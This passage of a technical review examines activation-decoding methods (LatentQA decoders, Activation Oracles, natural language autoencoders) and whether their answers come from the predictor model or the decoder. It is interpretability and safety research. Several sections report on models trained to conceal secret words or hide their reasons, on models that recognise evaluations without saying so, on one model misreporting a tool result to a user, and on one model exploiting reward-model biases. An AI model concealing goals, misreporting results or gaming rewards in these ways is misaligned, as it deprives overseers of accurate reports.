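| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
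| Average of the six | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The decoder never saw the text, so it must have got some information from the activations. But it may have needed only the name of the country, since it could supply the currency itself. The predictor could also have recalled the currency, and we can't tell from the score which of them supplied it.

The decoder and the text-only control tie at 0.64 only when all six kinds of fact get equal weight. If every example counts equally, the decoder scores about 0.71 and the control about 0.66, because the decoder did significantly better on both athlete tasks, which have the most examples. The predictor may have added something useful there. The decoder may also have done better because Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a model to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer. With another model,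 Ministral 8B, the text-only control scored 0.68 and the decoder 0.61.

The Patchscopes score is also uncertain. Li and colleagues got 0.38 when they ran the evaluation in parallel and 0.49 when they ran it one item at a time.

### Rebuilding the prompt

A decoder could achieve these scores by reconstructing the predictor's input and then answering as the text-only control does. To test whether the activations contain enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million passages from a web search dataset to reproduce a text from its activations (activation inversion).

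With the activations of every token, the reconstruction was almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activations, the best score was 13. One of these last-token models reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed texts and the questions to an ordinary Llama 3. With texts reconstructed from every token, it averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact, compared with 0.61 for the trained decoder reading the same layer, though the decoder did better on both athlete tasks. With texts reconstructed from a single token, the best average was 0.31. Patchscopes averaged 0.10 when it had one attempt from that layer.

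This resembles Nanda's worry about a probe that works out the Othello board from the moves. The experiment shows that a decoder could succeed this way, but not that the trained decoder does. The trained decoder may never form anything like a complete copy of the text.

Recovering the prompt and supplying knowledge are different problems, and one example from the study shows both. The predictor had read a phrase about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the decoder received activations from that same text for each question. When asked for the official currency, the decoder answered "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", which only repeats the prompt. When asked for the monetary unit, it answered "the New Zealand dollar", which isn't in the prompt and could have come from either model's knowledge. When the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder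 agreed that it was.

A prompt that the decoder recovers is at least accurate information about the predictor's input, unlike knowledge the decoder supplies itself, but an auditor usually has the prompt already. A text-only control can show that a test requires only the prompt, but it can't distinguish the decoder's knowledge from the predictor's when the two are the same.

### Facts that only the predictor learned

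Li and colleagues therefore created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the predictor on 36,000 biographies and interviews that mentioned these facts, while the decoder had only its usual LatentQA training. They then ran the predictor on a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", gave its activations to the decoder, and asked it for one of the six facts.

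There were three versions of the dataset. In the first, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the facts among the people, which makes him a skier from France. In the third, both the people and the facts are made up, as with Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. These are the trained decoder's scores:

| Fact | Fits the name | Shuffled | Wholly invented |
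|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The decoder's good score on the first version is not enough to show that it succeeded, because the text-only control, which had never encountered these people, also named the right country for 36% of them. In the version where the facts no longer fit the names, the decoder's score fell almost to zero, which strongly suggests that it had been guessing from the name.

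Li and colleagues confirmed this by scoring the decoder's answers about the shuffled predictor against the original facts, and the score for country was 0.94. The predictor had learned that Mohammad Aziz came from France, but the decoder usually gave the country that his name suggested. The decoder therefore supplied most of the knowledge in these answers, apart from the name.

Oddly, the decoder matched the stereotyped countries more often with the shuffled predictor (0.94) than with the predictor that had learned them (0.72). The names were the same, so the decoder's answers must also have depended on something else in the activations. For instance, fine-tuning may have changed how clearly the activations conveyed the name. So the decoder used the activations without reporting what the predictor had learned.

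The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear. To answer "Zephyrball", the decoder has to produce a word that wasn't in its training data, which is much harder than choosing the right familiar word. In the shuffled version, the answers are familiar words such as "France" and "skiing", so the low scores are more informative.

### Facts that only the decoder learned

In another pair of experiments, Li and colleagues also trained the decoder on the invented world. They made a larger version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each fact. They trained the predictor on all 200 people and the decoder on 160 of them, then tested the decoder on the other 40. The decoder had now seen words like "Zephyrball" in training, but only the predictor had been trained on which of the 40 played it.

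They also reversed the test. The predictor was an ordinary Llama 3 that knew nothing about the invented world, and the questions were about people only the decoder knew. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder should score zero here, because the activations contain none of the facts. Averaged over the six facts, the results were:

| Who knew the facts about the people tested | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Linear probe |
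|---|---|---|---|
| Only the predictor | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the decoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | not tested |

The reversed test shows that a decoder can state facts about people even when the predictor has never encountered those facts, so an auditor who took "Zephyrball" as evidence of what the predictor knew would be wrong.

It's less clear that the decoder was recalling facts about the right people. Before its LatentQA training, it correctly completed between 66% and 97% of sentences about people it knew for each type of fact except country. If it had recognised the names and used this knowledge, it should have scored well above 0.27, unless the LatentQA training had made it worse at recalling these facts.

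Guessing from a list of learned answers might explain much of the scores in both rows. With ten possible answers, a random guess is right 10% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer does better if some are more common than others. The comparison includes no such baseline. Li and colleagues also tested the linear probe on only 40 people, so a score of 0.25 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The similar scores therefore don't show that the probe and the decoder were reading the same information, or that either was reading much information.

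Patchscopes has an additional advantage in these comparisons, because it produces an output for each of the decoder's 32 layers and gets credit if any of them contains the answer. With ten equally common answers, four different guesses would include the right one 40% of the time, which is more than Patchscopes scored in either test. If all 32 outputs were independent random guesses, the figure would be

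1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97

Li and colleagues checked the effect of this scoring on the shuffled dataset. They asked an ordinary Llama 3 each question 32 times without giving it activations, and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. It scored 0.19 for both sports and board games, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Repeated guessing could therefore match most of Patchscopes' apparent success at reading activations.

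### Whether the predictor had recalled the fact

A decoder can't read a fact that isn't in the activations. The sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention a country, and the predictor may not retrieve "Veloria" until the text makes the country relevant. The language models that Tang and colleagues studied also seemed to retrieve the contents of boxes only when they were relevant.

Li and colleagues checked whether the predictor had learned the invented facts. It got between 50% and 92% of them right, depending on the kind of fact. But the check used sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", which prompt the predictor to retrieve the answer, while the activations for the decoder came from the sentence that gave only the name.

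The linear probe is the best evidence on what those activations contained. In the larger version, the predictor could name 97% of people's favourite sports when prompted, while the probe identified 25% from the activations for the person's name. Either the predictor mostly hadn't recalled the sport, or it had stored the sport in a form that the probe couldn't learn from 160 people. The results for country are even less informative, since the predictor itself got only 20% right.

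Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that prompting matters. The input listed a person's shuffled facts and ended with "Their name is", so the predictor had to recall who it was. They inserted the predictor's activations into a model that had learned the unshuffled version. Given activations from the last layers, this model produced part of the right name 14% of the time, but never the full name. When the predictor had also learned the unshuffled version, the score was zero. Without the words "Their name is", decoding failed completely.

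Li and colleagues give this result little weight because the second model was only completing the text the predictor was about to produce. But that is an advantage for finding out what the predictor knows, since the predictor had apparently worked out the first name and the second model reported it. The experiment could be repeated with facts such as countries, using sentences that make the predictor recall them.

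Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, reran the shuffled test with decoders trained on a wider range of tasks. They rebuilt the dataset with 100 people because the original wasn't public, and again used only "My name is" and the name as input. Their decoders for three open models got about 14% of the facts right, versus about 5% for an untrained decoder. A version for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the wider training made no clear difference for that model.

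Many of the possible answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so a decoder that always gave the same one would usually be right 3% to 5% of the time. A score of 14% therefore suggests that some of the predictor's own facts reached the decoder, which counts against the strongest reading of Li and colleagues' results, even though most of the facts did not reach the decoder.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that the predictor answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, on which guessing would score 50%. For two of the model families, the decoder did better on the yes-or-no questions than the predictor it was reading. The predictor may therefore have held facts that it couldn't use in that format, and a low decoder score may partly reflect how the predictor stored them.

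### Controls for the source of an answer

Besides teaching the predictor new facts, Li and colleagues suggest asking about events that happened after the decoder's training data ended. They also suggest finding inputs on which the two models disagree, and checking whether the decoder's answer changes when it receives the predictor's activations. Together with the weak points in their own experiments, this advice suggests the following checks:

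1. Give the decoder's underlying model the input text and the question without any activations. If it does as well as the decoder, the test can't show that the decoder learned anything further from the predictor.
2. Teach the predictor facts that the decoder doesn't know and couldn't guess from the context. The answers should still be words that the decoder can produce.
3. Reverse the test by asking about facts that only the decoder knows. It should decline to answer, or do no better than guessing.
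4. Keep the question the same and swap in activations from a different input or a different predictor. The answer should change to match the new source.
5. Check that the predictor recalled the fact on the input that produced the activations, since success on another prompt isn't enough.
6. Compare the score with the most common answer, and give every method the same number of attempts.

Passing the second and fourth checks would be good evidence that the information came from the predictor. It still wouldn't show that the predictor had drawn the conclusion, because the decoder could combine two facts that only the predictor knew, as a reporter could in the depot example.

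Later studies have applied some of these controls. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes of the more broadly trained decoders came from paraphrasing text near the activation, and that the decoders could sometimes answer from their own knowledge.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turned activation inversion into a standalone method. One model reconstructs the input from a single activation without seeing the question, and a separate model answers using only the reconstruction. Comparing the reconstruction with the original input shows which details the first model made up. If the reconstruction mentions only New Zealand and the answer is "dollar", the second model added the currency.

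This method scored 0.61 on questions about short texts read by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA decoder and 0.03 for Patchscopes. The comparison may favour the new method, because the language model that graded the answers had also provided the method's training rewards. In 28% of the new method's reconstructions, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions. All the questions were about what the text said, so the scores measure how well each method recovers the prompt, not whether it could report something the predictor had learned or inferred.

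Using a decoder from a different model family would make it easier to find facts that only one model knows. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral averaged only 0.08 on the six fact tasks and named Japan as paella's country of origin. They acknowledged that their training might have been inadequate. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) supports that explanation. It reports competitive results across model families, using a small adapter to convert each predictor's activations for a shared decoder. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 0.44 when the smaller Qwen3-4B read Llama's activations and 0.49 when Llama read its own. So a different decoder can recover much of the prompt, but these tests also don't show whether it can recover the predictor's own knowledge.

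Swapping activations can also provide a baseline. Some newer methods judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the original activations from it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets the chance level for this test by comparing the rebuilt activations with activations from other inputs. If the rebuilt activations match those almost as well as they match the originals, the description contains little specific information, even if it sounds plausible.

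*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead kept the text the same and changed the predictor. The researchers gave identical prompts to three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word, and had the same unmodified decoder describe the activations. At 12% to 25% of positions in the shared text, the decoder named the word that the version it was reading had been trained to conceal. Neither the prompt nor the decoder's own knowledge can explain why the answers differed, because both stayed the same.

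## Activation Oracles as general question-answering readers

Pan and colleagues trained their LatentQA decoder on questions about the instructions a model had received. Karvonen and colleagues used a much wider mix of tasks and called the resulting decoders Activation Oracles. They wanted a reader that could answer any question about a model's activations, including questions unlike those in its training. A reader this general can also infer plausible answers on its own in many ways.

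### How an oracle receives activations

For the three open models in the study, the oracle is the predictor's original model plus a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Training changes only the adapter, so switching it off restores the original model. Asking a question takes four steps:

1. Run the predictor on a text and record its activations at one or more tokens in a chosen layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle containing the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and the question.
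3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish its computation and generate an answer.

The addition in the third step follows the formula

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own list of numbers at the placeholder, *v* is the recorded list, and the double bars mean a list's length as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If *h* has length 50 and *v* has length 200, the formula shrinks *v* to length 50 before adding it to *h*. The oracle receives the activation's direction but not its size. Pan and colleagues replaced the decoder's activations rather than adding to them. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

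They trained each open-model oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 examples asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations, in web text and chat conversations.
- 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive or in the past tense.
- 64,000 were LatentQA questions about a model's instructions.

An oracle can do well on the largest group by recovering nearby text or by continuing that text as any language model would. The training doesn't penalise either approach, nor does it teach the oracle to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often answers when its confidence is low.

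### Secrets and fine-tuning

The hardest test used 20 models, each of which Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues told each model to reveal its word, then gave the oracle the model's activations and asked "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle got 21% right. The best earlier interpretability method, which passes intermediate activations through the model's output layer to see which words score highest, got 4%.

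The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle's weights came from the model before its fine-tuning. Without activations, the oracle could not have told the 20 models apart, and any fixed answer would have been right for only one of them. So the information must have come from the predictor. But these models had learned to give hints, so their activations might represent metal, yellow and jewellery rather than the word itself, and the oracle might have inferred "gold" from those clues as a human player would.

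Another set of models, based on Llama-3.3-70B, followed instructions written in base64, a standard text encoding. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues state that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but anyone can decode base64. Given activations from the whole prompt, the oracle may sometimes have recovered the encoded text and decoded it itself.

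On the models that concealed the user's gender, the oracle answered correctly about 97% of the time and again beat the earlier interpretability methods. Simple prompting was still competitive, and on one of the three kinds of secret, the best method without access to activations did better than the oracle. The most successful method of this kind had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

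In a fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues used the oracle to identify what fine-tuning had changed. They trained six models to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage dangerous sports, mixing ordinary chat into the training data. They ran each model and its original on the same request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the oracle describe the difference. The subtraction removes much of what comes from the prompt, so text recovery is less of a concern. GPT-5 then turned ten of these descriptions into a hypothesis. In some runs, it questioned both models first.

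The hypotheses scored about 2 out of 5, which meant they identified roughly the right topic. The best earlier method did equally well. Most of the models behaved normally on other topics, so a higher score may not have been possible. Since GPT-5 wrote the hypotheses, the score reflects its inference as well as the oracle's.

The open-model oracles scored about 14% on PersonaQA, which is only partial evidence against the claim that decoders rely on their own knowledge. The oracles recovered some of the predictor's facts, but most of their answers were wrong, and they didn't indicate which.

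### Tests that rule out nearby text

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles for the Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. In one test, the predictor worked on 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version that left out a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted the predictor's reasoning on both versions. They gave the oracle only the activations at those phrases and asked it about missing information.

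The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. This suggests it was responding mostly to the phrase. But the predictor may not have represented the gap, which would have left the oracle nothing to read. A probe trained on the same activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another experiment tested the oracle's explanations at points where the predictor was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the explanations were both correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers discarded those that a language model could give from the preceding text alone. In 15 problems, the researchers then changed an earlier step to give the predictor a different reason to reconsider, while keeping the words at the point of reading the same. Whenever the oracle correctly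 updated its explanation, it was repeating a keyword from just before that point.

Results on politically censored topics are hard to interpret because the oracle and the predictor share knowledge. Qwen3 models have learned facts about Tiananmen Square that they deny or refuse to discuss, and the oracle has the same facts in its weights. The oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them, apparently because oracle training had made it less censored. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle. The oracle's answers on these topics are therefore very weak evidence of what the predictor was concealing at that moment.

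In one experiment that favoured the oracle, the researchers pushed the predictor's activations towards the concept of a pirate so slightly that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model reading the text did not, so recovering the text couldn't explain the oracle's success.

Simpler tools often do as well as activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* and found three errors among 14 details. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were errors, and asking Qwen about its own accuracy worked similarly well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes on those tasks but never significantly outperform them. For a fixed question with enough labelled examples, a linear probe is usually the better choice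 because it can do much less inference of its own.

### What gives an oracle room to infer

Like the LatentQA decoder, an oracle receives the activations early enough to have nearly all its layers left for inference (34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B), and it can use those layers again for every word it writes. Karvonen and colleagues compared adding the activations after the first and second layers, a choice that barely changes how many layers are left. Adding them much later would leave fewer layers for inference, but perhaps also too few for understanding the question.

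Supplying more activations makes answers more accurate but makes it harder to tell where they came from. Bauer and colleagues found that invented details became less common as they supplied activations from more tokens. When they asked why a model was about to change course, the average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one token to 2.10 with 50. The score matched that of a language model reading the full text when about 20 tokens were used, and exceeded it with 50. But more tokens also make it easier for the oracle to rebuild the text and answer from that. Karvonen and colleagues used mostly single activations for the yes-or-no questions in training because the oracle could have solved many of them this way if given the full sequence.

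The choice of tokens the decoder reads can matter as much as its training. A decoder trained only on LatentQA questions named 4.4% of the secret words when it read the whole prompt and 21.6% when it read only the token where the assistant's turn begins. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which choice works better.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that, for Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy on secret words was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. In Gemma-2-9B, the best of the depths used in training was a quarter of the way through. A failure at one layer therefore doesn't show that the predictor lacks the information.

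The wording of a question can supply part of the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting, a "yes" adds very little to what the question already contained. Open questions avoid this but often get useless replies. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of the answers to 77 questions as vague or generic.

Yes-or-no questions can also make an oracle look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues tested whether the original oracle could detect a model giving in to a user's opinion. It scored 50%, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. When they instead compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUC was 0.83. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor results of Jakkli and colleagues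 largely to this tendency to answer "No", but Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC for a similar task and got only 0.60.

An oracle that shares weights with the predictor can read its activations more easily, but it also has the predictor's knowledge and tendencies. If it reads the predictor's text, it can recreate the activations. Bauer and colleagues trained such a copy on the text instead of the activations and it performed similarly, though they don't consider the result reliable enough to be strong evidence.

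The oracle also needs to be trained from a model that lacks the behaviour it is meant to identify. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* describes oracles that rarely identified an unusual behaviour when the models they were trained from already had it. Some behaviours emerge during a model's first stage of training, so an earlier version without them may not exist. Further training can also leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

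Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage text recovery with better training questions. They had a language model split a predictor's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. This change helped the most, and all their changes together raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. However, an oracle can also answer such questions by working out for itself how the reasoning would continue, and the training rewards this.

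### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

Torrielli and colleagues studied the oracles' confidence using the secret words, because each answer is clearly right or wrong. They tested four oracles on every combination of 20 words, 100 predictor prompts and three oracle questions, for a total of 6,000 cases per oracle and method. One method asked the oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Another sampled 20 answers and measured how many agreed. A third, forced choice, compared the probabilities the oracle assigned to the 20 possible words instead of having it write freely.

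The AUC columns show how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Right, written answer | Right, forced choice | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

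Stated confidence was useless. For Qwen3.6-27B it was on average higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

A useful confidence should also be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (*nᵦ* / *n*) · |*aᵦ* − *cᵦ*|

where *nᵦ* is the number of answers in a group, *n* is the total, *aᵦ* is the share that were right, and *cᵦ* is their average confidence. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right in 21.7% of cases, so its error was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. The error for agreement between samples ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 across the four oracles at the default setting, and for forced choice from 0.08 to 0.13.

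Most wrong written answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password", often copying from the question, or wrote nothing. Under forced choice, it picked the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so it often had relevant information that it left out of its written answer. But choosing a word from a list requires less information than writing it unprompted. An oracle that had read only "something metallic" could pick "gold" over "moon" and "cloud". Forced choice is therefore a sensitive way to detect a secret, but weaker evidence that the predictor represents that exact word.

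An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates, so they have to rely on something like agreement among repeated samples. Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers that at least eight of ten samples gave. This raised accuracy on secret words from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

These figures apply to a task in which the oracle can't know the answer in advance. On other questions, an oracle that relies on its own knowledge may give the same answer every time. For example, the PersonaQA decoder that assigned people the countries their names suggested could have produced very consistent samples, but that consistency would have provided no information about the predictor.

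### Reading evaluation awareness

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether oracles could tell that a model had recognised it was being evaluated, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention this recognition in its reasoning. The symbol's presence or absence gave them a label for each prompt. They then gave activations from before the symbol appeared to an oracle built from the original model, which had never learned what § meant, and asked it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

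The best version of the test read the activations just before the model began its reasoning.

| Test set | Original model as reader, AUC | Activation Oracle, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.431 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.196 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.294 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.512 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.362 | 0.632 |

The apparent improvement is misleading, because an AUC well below 0.5 means that the reader's scores are informative but reversed. Reversing the original model's answers would give a median of 0.638, slightly better than the oracle's, so oracle training seems mainly to have corrected the direction of the answer for this question. When Donnelly and colleagues let the original model use whichever of 18 versions of the test suited it best, its median was 0.580. They conclude that the oracle adds at most a little information.

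The best linear probe reached a median of 0.661. A method that scores activations by how strongly they point towards words about evaluation reached 0.717. Donnelly and colleagues found none of the methods reliable.

Even a much better score would have been hard to interpret, because the symbol appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions. An oracle could recover such a prompt and infer that it was a test, whether or not the predictor had.

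### Leads and evidence

An oracle's answer can count as evidence when neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge could have supplied it, as with the secret words. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used another good control, in which two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995, even after the reasoning was removed so that the transcripts had the same structure. An oracle couldn't pass this kind of test by recovering the text. Most questions an auditor asks have no such control, so the oracle's answers to them are leads to check.

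Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes oracles that write a free-form explanation of each activation instead of answering a question, so no question can suggest the answer. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. At the next token, the oracle described the assistant as about to complete a deceptive response.

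Anyone who had recovered the conversation could have given the same explanation, so it was only a lead. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Features for deception became active after the model gave the false number. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it wrote one questioning the result. But a map of the computation showed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had drawn on that work. It had apparently identified the answer as misleading only afterwards, which the oracle's explanation alone wouldn't have revealed.

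In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The message began "Mom is sleeping in the next room" and mentioned vodka only later. At the word "next", before the activations could reflect the vodka, the oracle already described the text as opening with Russian. An oracle with the same weights as the model might have recovered the English words up to that point and made the same guess itself. But an autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". The autoencoder can't reason about who might have written a message, so the feature is better evidence than the oracle's description that the model had made the guess.

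## Natural language autoencoders and checking a description by reconstruction

Activation Oracles learn from questions whose answers people know, so their training can't check what they report about anything else. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) proposes a check that doesn't need known answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A close match means the description carried a lot of information about the activation. The pair of models is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and uses it to audit its own models.

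### Training two models on a round trip

The describing model is the verbalizer, a decoder model that writes freely instead of answering a question. The rebuilding model is the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the predictor, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the predictor on a text, record its activation at one token about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1.
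2. Put the activation in the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token, and let the verbalizer write a description.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, which outputs a list of numbers of the same length.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original, and adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions that led to close matches more likely.

The loss is

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²

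where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description, *r*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, and ‖…‖² adds up the squared differences between their entries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / *L*₀

*L*₀ is the loss from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. If *L*₀ were 0.5 and the reconstructor's loss were 0.15 (invented figures), the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

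An untrained copy of the predictor writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never seen such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about as it predicted the next word. Training both models on these guesses brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4, and training on the round trip from activation to text and back then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss doesn't reward readable English, and in early runs without Claude's guesses, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

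### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that an earlier Claude model represents the rhyme before it starts the second line. At the line break, the verbalizer described a humorous verse about an animal and suggested "He was a hungry rabbit" as a possible ending. It also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt, such as one about wearing a white jacket.

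To test whether Opus was using this plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted:

*Δ* = *r*(edited description) − *r*(original description)

They then added a multiple of *Δ* to the predictor's activation at the line break. About half the time, Opus wrote a new rhyme, such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

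The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt told Opus that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the edit may work like an extra line in the prompt. In that case the activation affects the choice, but it could just as well hold a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs as a belief.

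### Use in audits

On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so they are mainly useful for comparing verbalizers.

The audits cover questions that the text doesn't settle, such as whether the model suspects a test without saying so. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding and 26% in a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1% of real conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the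 model never voiced any suspicion. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model away from the idea of a test, and rose when they steered it towards that idea.

Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that encoded only benchmark formatting would behave the same way under all of these changes. The verbalizer could then infer the rest, much as an oracle can recognise an exam question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to do this than a model answering a follow-up question, because it sees one activation rather than the whole conversation. They also acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't encode. One activation may be enough for this kind of inference if it conveys "multiple-choice chemistry question".

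The source of the knowledge is even harder to establish in the auditing game. The predictor was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the predictor to exploit 47 of the biases and hide its reason for doing so. An AI auditor with a verbalizer, but without the training data, discovered the reason in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

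The verbalizer's own training text didn't include the invented research, but it began as a copy of the altered predictor, which had learned it. An activation that represented only chocolate in a recipe could therefore have prompted the verbalizer to add "known reward model biases" from its own weights. The auditor would still have learned something true about what the predictor knew, but not whether that knowledge was active while the predictor wrote the recipe. One result suggests that the activations did contribute: verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and earlier work on the same predictor had also found no features for reward-model bias in later layers.

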